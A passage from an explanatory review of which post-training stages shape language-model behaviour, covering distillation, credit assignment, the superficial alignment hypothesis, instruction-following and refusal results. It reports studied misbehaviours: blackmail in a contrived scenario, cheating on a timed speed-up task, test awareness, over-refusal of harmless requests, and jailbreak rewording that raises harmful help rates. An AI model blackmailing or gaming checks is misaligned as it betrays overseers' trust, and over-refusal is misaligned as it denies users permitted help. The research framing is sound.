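The most serious confound is distillation. Contractors wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, but developers now often get SFT answers from other models. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers for Olmo 3 Think, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 generated answers for Olmo 3 Instruct. These teachers had already gone through preference tuning or RL, so a model trained on their answers can acquire behaviour during SFT that RLHF first produced in the teacher. One reader of the Gemini post asked whether "SFT" there included training on another model's outputs, which matters a good deal for interpreting the comparison.

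Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) tested how much the source of the SFT answers matters. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash in four separate runs on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. Each run used answers from a different source: Olmo's original dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The team measured three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after its usual SFT, which are doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing negative emotion when a user keeps saying it is wrong.

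The student still doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but did neither when trained on Olmo's answers to the same prompts. With the other two teachers, the student's scores also moved toward the teacher's own. But negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which teacher answered them, so a student doesn't inherit every behaviour from its teacher.

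Filtering was a poor test of where a trait came from. For about 7% of the prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. So a developer who deletes the obvious examples and sees no change can't conclude that the SFT data played no part.

The experiment does not establish how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired its traits, though Google DeepMind notes that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has learned it, for example through RL. Liu, Xu and colleagues started with teachers whose training they controlled, and found that students picked up the teachers' leanings from data that contained no explicit opinion questions. Outsiders rarely know enough about how a commercial teacher was trained to trace a behaviour back past the teacher.

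### Other reasons a comparison can mislead

Different stages usually use different data, and changing the dataset can matter as much as changing the method. In the InstructGPT experiments, replacing the demonstrations with academic tasks lowered labellers' preference for the SFT model about as much as PPO raised it.

The amount of training differs too. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) compared the two methods on OPT-350M, a small model. SFT had two passes through its data, while DPO had one and used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The researchers suspect that DPO could beat SFT with cleaner data and adequate training. Raghavendra, summarising more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, says that each preference example carries a weaker signal than a demonstration. Preference tuning may therefore look ineffective only because its dataset was too small.

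A stage can also appear to contribute little because an earlier stage has already produced most of the effect. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests after SFT, preference tuning can raise that rate by at most two percentage points, even if it would have reached 98% without SFT. Karouzos and colleagues similarly explain that DPO removed little variety from Olmo 3 Think's answers because SFT had already removed most of it.

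Comparing an SFT model with an unprompted base model can overstate what SFT contributed, because a prompt might have revealed the same behaviour. Raghavendra notes that many of a base model's abilities are hard to elicit, so it is difficult to tell whether the model has learned them. In the InstructGPT experiments, a carefully designed prompt alone was enough to make labellers like GPT-3's answers more. Safety behaviour can also come from pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time against an ordinary base model and 2.9% of the time against one whose pretraining included regular reflection on safety.

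Finally, the choice of benchmark can determine the result. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Lu and colleagues' web copy by 11.7 points on AdvBench and by 51.9 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, though a model ought to refuse both sets of requests. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on synthetic documents about AI misalignment made misaligned behaviour more common, but they did not test realistic agentic tasks, so the finding may not extend to such tasks.

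### Dividing the credit between two stages

Even without these problems, there would be no unique way to divide the credit between the stages. **In this hypothetical example, with invented figures,** a laboratory trains four versions of a model and scores how well each follows instructions.

| Training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 20 |
| SFT alone | 60 |
| Preference tuning alone | 50 |
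| SFT, then preference tuning | 70 |

Together the stages add 50 points. Each stage's share depends on which one the laboratory counts first.

| Order of counting | Credit to SFT | Credit to preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT first | 60 − 20 = 40 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Preference tuning first | 70 − 50 = 20 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Average of both orders | 30 | 20 |

SFT accounts for four-fifths of the gain when the stages are counted in the usual order, and two-fifths when they are counted in the other order. The average of the two is SFT's Shapley value, which comes from a game theory rule for sharing out a joint gain. The rule treats the stages evenly, but 20 of the 50 points could come from either stage, and splitting them equally is a convention rather than a fact about the model.

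Zhang and colleagues' definition gives another result. Removing SFT from the full pipeline lowers the score by 20 points and removing preference tuning lowers it by 10, so 20 points of the gain are credited to neither stage.

*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) reports real figures of this kind. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to turn problems into a mathematical form that a computer can solve, and measured its accuracy. The last two columns show their results, averaged in the same way.

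| Second method | Neither | SFT alone | Second method alone | Both | Average credit to SFT | Average credit to second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.1% | 34.1% | 18.9% | 40.2% | 23 points | 8 points |
| GRPO | 9.1% | 34.1% | 23.5% | 58.3% | 30 points | 19 points |

The paper calls SFT "by far the dominant driver" of the improvement. This is reasonable when SFT is paired with DPO, but less so with GRPO, which added 24.2 points after SFT had added 25.0. GRPO alone added only 14.4, so SFT seems to have made it more effective. The losses from removing each stage separately add up to 59.0 points, more than the total gain of 49.2. The starting model had already been through post-training, so "neither" and "alone" in this row refer only to the new training.

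The averages also use a single score for "both", taken from models that always had SFT first. If the hypothetical laboratory trained in the reverse order and scored 62, the total gain would be 42 points instead of 50, so the two orders would be dividing up different totals.

### Reading a claim that a stage "teaches" something

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) concludes from experiments in Hausa that SFT teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to refuse. One SFT model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO reduced this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. But 11% was close to the base model's rate, so DPO may have repaired a fault that SFT introduced. The comparison also lacks a model trained with DPO alone. The paper attributes the drop to DPO pairs that ranked refusing above complying, but that ranking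 by itself would encourage more refusals.

These questions apply to any claim of this kind:

- How did the base model score with a good prompt or a few examples?
- Who or what wrote the SFT answers, and if it was a model, how had its developers trained it?
- Did the stages have the same prompts and comparable amounts of data and training?
- Did the researchers train a version without the stage, and one with that stage alone?
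- Does the effect survive a change of dataset under the same algorithm, or a change in the order of the stages?
- How much room did the previous stage leave for the score to move?
- Does the result hold on a second benchmark and in a second model family?

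## Does supervised fine-tuning teach instruction-following, or reveal it?

Pretraining text contains many questions followed by answers, for example on web forums. A base model might therefore be able to follow instructions before fine-tuning, and give useless replies only because an answer is not the most likely continuation of the prompt. If so, SFT reveals the ability instead of teaching it. The evidence for this is good for open requests, where any helpful answer will do, but weaker for exact constraints, such as a word limit.

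### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts with answers, without any preference tuning. InstructGPT was trained on more than ten times as many demonstrations. According to an expert's account in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on systems that summarise research, human judges rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

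Zhou and colleagues explained the result with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as the claim that knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment teaches a model which formats to use with people. LIMA's good result with 1,000 examples is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that another 100,000 would have added nothing.

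The same year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues published URIAL, a method that needs no fine-tuning. They first compared base models with their tuned versions. At each position in a tuned model's answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked whether its most likely next token was the one that came next there. It usually was, and the exceptions were mostly stylistic, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. They then wrote URIAL's fixed prompt, which describes the task and gives a few example exchanges. Base models given this prompt answered new requests well.

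The token comparison is limited evidence because the base model always continues from the tuned model's words. GPT-3 answered the moon-landing prompt with more exercises, but given the first sentence of an explanation, it might have agreed with InstructGPT on most of the remaining tokens. Two models can therefore agree at nearly every position and still behave quite differently when each writes its own answer. The prompting result is stronger evidence because the base model wrote whole answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that results like those of LIMA and URIAL show only that superficial methods work to some degree, and don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

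### Training on answers without instructions

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested the hypothesis by removing the instructions from SFT. Ordinary SFT minimises −log π(y | x), where x is the instruction and y is the answer. Their method, response tuning, replaces x with m, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and minimises −log π(y | m). The model trains on thousands of answers without their instructions. At test time it receives an instruction in the usual chat format. If SFT had to teach the link between instructions and answers, the model should write fluent answers that are unrelated to the instruction.

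They trained four base models on the answers from three datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 answers from GPT-4, Dolly has 15,000 from human annotators, and the third set is LIMA's 1,000, which came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow as well as from its creators. Human evaluators then judged the models' answers to 805 instructions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Source of training answers | Acceptable answers after ordinary SFT | Acceptable answers after response tuning | Judged more helpful: SFT / tie / response tuning |
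|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 99% | 97% | 16% / 80% / 4% |
| Dolly | 96% | 87% | 21% / 72% / 7% |
| LIMA | 93% | 87% | 13% / 82% / 5% |

Evaluators rejected 95% of the untuned model's answers, so response tuning closed most of the gap without any examples that paired instructions with answers. An and colleagues report that models can learn to refuse unsafe requests in the same way. Putting example answers in the prompt without their instructions also worked.

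When GPT-4 had to choose between ordinary SFT models and response-tuned ones, it chose the SFT models about 60% of the time. An and colleagues looked at cases where the response-tuned model lost and found that the SFT model had often picked a format better suited to the request. So paired examples do seem to teach a model which kind of answer goes with which kind of instruction.

The experiment shows that the ability existed before SFT, but it doesn't show that the models learned it from ordinary text. The base models date from 2023 and 2024, when the web already contained many chatbot transcripts and instruction datasets. Some developers also deliberately add instruction data to pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did in midtraining. If a model learned to follow instructions from such material, it was still taught to do so, but before SFT.

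### More data keeps improving harder tasks

Chat is a forgiving test, because a judge can like an answer that is wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with objective scores instead. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following or questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores followed a power law,

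P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 10, ten times as much data would multiply the score by about 1.26. The gains were steadier in mathematics, coding and multi-step questions than in instruction-following.

They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. The judge did choose the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, so win rates are not always this misleading. Still, a study that relies on them can easily miss a large difference in ability.

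To find out what the extra data improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers. A hundred examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. In mathematics, the total number of mistakes correlated slightly more closely with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with formatting errors (r² = 0.93). Each correlation is based on only four versions of the model, so the difference between them is weak evidence compared with the continued fall in reasoning errors.

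It still doesn't follow that SFT taught the model mathematics, because the curve would rise in the same way if more training data made an existing ability more reliable. An and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.7% on GSM8K before tuning, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and 51.0% after SFT on Alpaca. The model and test conditions differ from those of Raghavendra and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the worked examples alone brought out a good deal of ability.

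### Measuring how much a base model lacks

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think that the dispute persists because nobody has defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They propose to measure the information that someone must add to a model before it performs well:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Measuring all of them in bits lets us compare LIMA's few examples with URIAL's prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

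The main experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage. For Olmo 3, this was before midtraining added instruction data. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Half a kilobyte is too little information to teach arithmetic from scratch, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights.

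Reaching a model's best score took much longer programs. For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, the shortest that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found were about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. But post-training also raised the best score, from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval for the smaller SmolLM3. Either it added something the base model lacked, or there was a better way of adapting the base model that they didn't find. They can't rule out the second, because every program length they report is only an upper bound. The post-training data also included training sets for both benchmarks, which could account for part of the change.

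Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition answers the objection about extra data by making the target score explicit. A task can need a program of half a kilobyte to reach one score and several megabytes to reach a slightly higher one, so LIMA's result and the power law are compatible. But this makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. They decline to say how short the program must be, or how high the score, for a task to count as superficial, and without thresholds it is hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis.

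*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* had used a different boundary, counting as superficial only what a model can do after changes to its final output layer. By that standard, GSM8K requires more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, because it produces long programs and low scores. A prompt of a few hundred bytes can do more, so a model that fails after output-layer training may still have the knowledge, and the failure is poor evidence that it doesn't.

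### Helpfulness and exact compliance

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs. IFBench does the same with constraints that IFEval lacks, so it is a better test of whether a model has learned to obey constraints in general. Some constraints are easy to meet by accident. The best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues obtained from a randomly initialised model was 26.6% on IFEval, compared with 1.1% on GSM8K.

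The table combines the results by stage from *Tülu 3* and from Ettinger and colleagues. Both sets begin with the SFT model, so neither includes a score for the base model. The nearest substitute is 68.5% on IFEval, the best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues achieved by adapting the pretrained Olmo 3 7B. Some of their adaptations involved fine-tuning, so this is not a raw base score.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL |
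|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | IFEval | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 (93.8 after longer RL) |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 (68.1 after longer RL) |

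How much SFT contributes depends heavily on its data. The Tülu 3 SFT set included 29,980 examples that GPT-4o wrote to cover the 25 types of constraint in IFEval. They were part of a larger group of "persona" data, including mathematics and coding, for which GPT-4o wrote tasks from the viewpoints of many imagined people. After SFT, the 8B model scored 72.8 on IFEval with the full Tülu 3 set, 53.6 without the persona data, and 42.3 with the older Tülu 2 dataset.

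Helpfulness on open requests depended on different data. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to such requests, removing the persona data raised the 8B model's win rate only from 12.4% to 13.5%. Removing WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, lowered the win rate to 7.5% but lowered the IFEval score by less than three points. Training on ordinary conversations can therefore make a model more helpful without teaching it to follow precise instructions, such as writing a set number of paragraphs.

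Ettinger and colleagues also found that the effect of SFT depends on the data, while choosing data for Olmo 3. An earlier Olmo model fine-tuned on 100,000 reasoning examples scored 35.7 on IFEval. Adding ordinary chat data raised this to 48.8, and adding up to 100,000 examples with explicit constraints raised it to 70.4. Every version had gone through SFT, so it would be misleading to say only that "SFT teaches instruction-following" when the effect ranges from modest to very large.

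DPO raised the Tülu 3 8B model's IFEval score by 8.3 points. The preference objective could explain this gain, but so could extra practice, since the prompts available for DPO included about 85,000 with constraints, nearly three times as many as in SFT. The 70B model's IFEval score rose by only half a point, while its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 26.3% to 49.6%. For that model, DPO made a judge prefer the answers much more often but barely affected compliance with instructions.

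In both Olmo 3 Think models, DPO lowered IFEval and IFBench scores. The IFEval drops of 2.0 and 3.3 points are larger than the typical variation between runs, which Ettinger and colleagues put at about 0.9 points. Fewer than 23,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts came from the sets built around precise instructions. The preference pairs also favoured a strong model's answer over a weak model's, whether or not the strong model had obeyed the constraint. The training data may therefore have done little to reward compliance.

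The largest gains for Olmo 3 came from RL, which raised IFEval scores by 12.3 points in the 7B model and 8.4 in the 32B model. The training used about 30,000 prompts with constraints and rewarded answers that passed a check for those constraints. IFBench scores rose by about 13 points in both models, so the models did not merely memorise the types of constraint in IFEval. Extending RL for the 32B model from 750 to 2,300 steps added another 20.5 points on IFBench.

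SFT and RL both used a checking program, so the program alone does not explain why RL did better. For Olmo 3's SFT data, Ettinger and colleagues kept an answer to a precise instruction only if it passed an automatic check, and the 7B model's set had about 359,000 such examples. RL did better with fewer prompts, perhaps because the model was trained on its own answers and penalised for its failures, or because it tried each prompt many times. Nobody trained a model with SFT on an equal number of correct answers, the control that nearly closed the gap in Hou and colleagues' experiments on reasoning. DPO may also have contributed, despite the scores in its own column, since Ettinger and colleagues report larger improvements from RL when DPO came first.

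### Splitting a fixed budget

A laboratory with a limited budget for training examples has to decide how to divide it between demonstrations and preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared the options in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, using Llama and Qwen base models with up to 8 billion parameters and totals of 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples, and SFT on the demonstrations came before DPO on the preference pairs. The researchers scored summarisation and general helpfulness by win rate, instruction-following by IFEval and mathematics by GSM8K.

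With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more, a mixture worked best, often with about three preference pairs for every demonstration. On all the tasks except instruction-following, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations. This is evidence against treating preference tuning as a minor final step, at least when data are the main expense.

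The price of each kind of example could change the advice. A GPT-4o demonstration cost the researchers 0.23 cents and a preference label 0.11 cents. Published estimates for human work are $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference label. The researchers simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and still recommended putting most of a larger budget into preferences, unless demonstrations were much cheaper.

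Without SFT, DPO brought little or no improvement on any task in the smaller base models. In larger models it eventually helped with summarisation and instruction-following, but improved mathematics only modestly. The researchers call DPO's poor performance without SFT the cold-start problem. With a total budget of 10,000 examples, they then tried using 1,000 or 100 for SFT. Using less than 10% of a budget for SFT was enough to improve results on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%, while the benefit for instruction-following was more gradual.

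Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the mathematics answers to see what had gone wrong. The base model often replied with a word or a phrase, even when the prompt asked for numbered reasoning in a set format. DPO alone encouraged some step-by-step working but did not teach the format. With a little SFT first, the model followed the format reliably. They suggest that DPO alone struggled because it penalises movement away from the reference model, which here was the base model and rarely reasoned in steps. Weakening the penalty did improve the mathematics scores slightly. SFT's role here is close to the one the superficial alignment hypothesis gives it, in which a few demonstrations establish a format that lets the model use what it learned in pretraining.

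The mathematics comparison may overstate the harm of skipping SFT, however. The demonstrations used prompts from GSM8K's own training set, so they were more like the test questions than the preference pairs, which used synthetic problems from Tülu 3. The cold start may also be due partly to learning from stored pairs, since Bansal and colleagues' RL runs often did well without SFT when the model learned from its own attempts.

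## Which stage makes a model refuse harmful requests?

SFT can teach a model to refuse most openly harmful requests if its training answers include refusals. Preference tuning and RL then raise or lower the refusal rate, depending on what they reward. This is evidence against the older view that harmlessness comes from RLHF, although one large open model gained most of its refusals during RL.

### Early safety training

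The best-known early assistants don't show which stage produces refusals. InstructGPT's developers left refusals to later work. Laboratories that took up the problem often trained for safety in both stages, so tests of their finished models measure the combined effect. For example, *RISA* (2026), a paper about correcting refusals after training, reports that Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used SFT on answers that the model had criticised and revised itself, then RL on preferences from an AI. Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023) had safety SFT on demonstrations of safe answers, then safety RLHF with a separate reward model for safety.

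In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues tried SFT alone, adding refusals to ordinary instruction data for LLaMA models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites this work for the estimate that a model trained on data with about 5% refusals will often answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. When the data contained too many refusals, the models also turned down harmless requests.

An and colleagues found that harmful requests are largely unnecessary in the data used to teach a model to refuse them. In their response-tuning experiments, they mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers and trained models on these responses without the requests. The resulting Gemma-2-9B models refused unsafe requests far more often than a model trained without refusals. They needed more examples than models given ordinary SFT to reach similar refusal rates, and wrongly refused harmless requests about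 as often. Each refusal explained which safety policy the missing request had broken, so the model could learn what kinds of request to refuse. But it still had to recognise such requests, an ability it probably acquired in pretraining.

Base models can refuse harmful requests without any fine-tuning. URIAL's prompt contains four example exchanges, including one refusal. When An and colleagues deleted the user's messages from all four, the base models scored about as well on safety as with the full prompt.

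### Gemini after SFT alone

Google DeepMind tested the division of labour on much larger models. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them SFT on Gemini's usual data, and stopped there. It then compared them with the production versions, which had gone through all the later training, on four kinds of test:

- how often the model gives an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt, and how often it refuses a harmless prompt that looks harmful;
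- how often it makes the wrong decision in a written dilemma about AI alignment, and how often it seems aware that it is in a test;
- how often it cheats when asked to speed up a program that a fixed script times;
- how often various behaviours appear in its reasoning and answers on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

The team calls the scores of the SFT-only and production models "remarkably similar" across the tests. It had not expected this, and concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined. It warns against extending the claim to other model families, and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. Automatic raters judged most of the behaviours, and the team thinks many of the cases the raters flagged in the user prompts were false alarms.

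The two versions may have scored alike because Google's later training contained little safety material, in which case a laboratory with more extensive safety RL might get a different result. The model may also have already refused nearly every harmful prompt after SFT, leaving little room for RL to improve the score.

The conclusion also depends on what was in the SFT data, which the team does not describe. The data might contain refusals written by people, answers from a model with safety instructions in its prompt, or answers from an earlier Gemini that had learned to refuse through RL. The last would be distillation, which gave a Gemini student some of its teacher's traits in Google DeepMind's follow-up experiments.

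### Olmo 3 at each stage

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm, and 1,200 from AILuminate, an English-language safety benchmark. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave substantive help. The last column shows the results from SORRY-Bench's own, stricter judge.

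| Checkpoint | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

Both branches made nearly all of their improvement by the end of SFT. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and removed about two-thirds of that checkpoint's remaining unsafe answers on both benchmarks.

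An answer counts as safe if it contains no substantive help, so a base model that rambles or continues with more questions is scored as safe without refusing anything. SFT makes a model much better at answering, which by itself should increase the number of unsafe answers. The drop from 39.0% to 8.9% therefore probably understates how much SFT taught the model to refuse.

DPO then made both branches less safe. After it, Instruct gave only about ten more unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, but about 49 more on AILuminate, and scoring with SORRY-Bench's own judge showed a rise of more than ten percentage points. When Latif and colleagues reran the Instruct SFT checkpoint with different amounts of randomness in its answers, its rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate stayed between 5.2% and 6.4% at ordinary settings. The rate after DPO was 8.9%, which is above that range.

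Latif and colleagues do not explain the rise, but one possible cause is Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs. If the stronger model complied with a borderline request and the weaker one refused, the pair would train the model to comply. If both complied, the pair would favour the more capable answer. Such pairs encourage refusal only where the stronger model refuses more than the weaker one. Testing this explanation would require repeating DPO on the same prompts, with refusals always chosen for the harmful ones.

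The last stage, RL, lowered the unsafe rate for both branches on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate it lowered the rate for Think and slightly raised it for Instruct. The final Think model gave more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. This gap need not come from a training stage at all. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights, and Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. (The smallest increase, in the 8-billion-parameter model, was not statistically significant.)

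### What RL does to refusals

The name of a training stage is a poor guide to its effect. For example, the RL-Zero branch of Olmo 3 skips SFT and DPO, and its five models were all trained with reinforcement learning but rewarded for different tasks.

| RL-Zero training | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
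| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| Precise instruction-following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |

The base model fulfilled 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. RL on general chat raised that rate by 16.7 points, while RL on precise instructions lowered it by 28.7. If the chat reward favoured full and useful answers, the model would have learned to help with everything, including requests that the base model had been too incoherent to fulfil, which would explain the increase.

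The low rate after training on precise instructions is harder to explain. A program that counts paragraphs or looks for required words isn't designed to reward refusals. The model might have learned to satisfy such checks with thin or evasive text, which the judge would count as safe. Latif and colleagues measured harmful help rather than refusals, so their figures can't show whether the model refused or wrote text of this kind. The figures therefore don't establish that practice in following instructions makes a model careful.

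Results from a larger Olmo model suggest that SFT does not fully determine whether a model refuses harmful requests. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Think model on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training and harmless prompts that resemble them.

| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
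|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 17.6% | 99.2% |
| After DPO | 17.5% | 99.6% |
| After RL | 25.6% | 99.7% |
| After longer RL | 71.7% | 92.3% |

Here RL supplied about three-quarters of the final refusal rate, most of it in the extended run. Comparing only the SFT model with the first finished version would have suggested that later training made little difference, much as Google DeepMind concluded for Gemini. The scores don't show what in the RL data or rewards produced the jump, but they suggest that recognising a disguised request may need different training from refusing an open one. Latif and colleagues similarly found that the most effective of 20 ways of rewording SORRY-Bench requests raised one small model's rate of helping with them from 13.1% to 91.5%.

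Even a reward designed for safety may fail to produce refusals. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO on 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The reward went up when the model withheld harmful help or answered a harmless request well. During training, they put a safety policy in the prompt so that the model would produce enough refusals to learn from. Without the policy in the prompt, 15.4% of the model's responses were unsafe before training and 15.2% were unsafe after.

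A different algorithm with the same kind of reward reduced the share to 9.9%. It makes small random changes to the model's weights and moves towards the versions that score best, while staying close to the starting model. GRPO had a higher average reward during training, so its model may have learned to follow the safety policy when given it, but not to behave safely without it. The two runs used different amounts of data and each had a single random seed, so they are weak evidence about which algorithm is better. They show, however, that a high safety reward in training can fail to carry over to ordinary use.

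### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses everything gives no unsafe answers. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, K2-V2 70B Instruct came close to this extreme, refusing 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and answering only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Any claim that a stage made a model safer therefore has to account for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes safety RL on a small Qwen model, measures the refusal rate separately from the safety of the answers.

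Ordinary SFT can cause over-refusal in a simple way. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the loss for safety SFT as a weighted sum:

loss = α · Σ −log π(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) · Σ −log π(answer | harmless request)

A larger α puts more weight on refusing and less on being useful. The choice of harmless requests also matters. Suppose these are recipes and essay topics, while many of the harmful requests contain the word "kill". A model can then reach a low loss by refusing any request that contains that word, and it will refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. The loss corrects this only if the developer includes harmless requests like this one, with proper answers.

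Preference tuning can correct the same mistake with a pair in which the answer is preferred to the refusal. Comparisons seem well suited to this because the developer can pick out requests that the model wrongly refuses, though SFT can also train on the better answers.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of teaching refusal to base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One was plain SFT. Another was SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which learns from pairs of answers without a reference model. Its loss adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

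ORPO loss = −log π(a | x) − λ log σ( log odds(a | x) − log odds(b | x) )

Here a is the chosen answer, b is the rejected one, and λ is the weight of the preference term. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the answer's average probability per token. ORPO therefore combines imitation and preference tuning in a single stage, so the comparison shows what preferences add to SFT rather than how they work alone.

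| Model | Training | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
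| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

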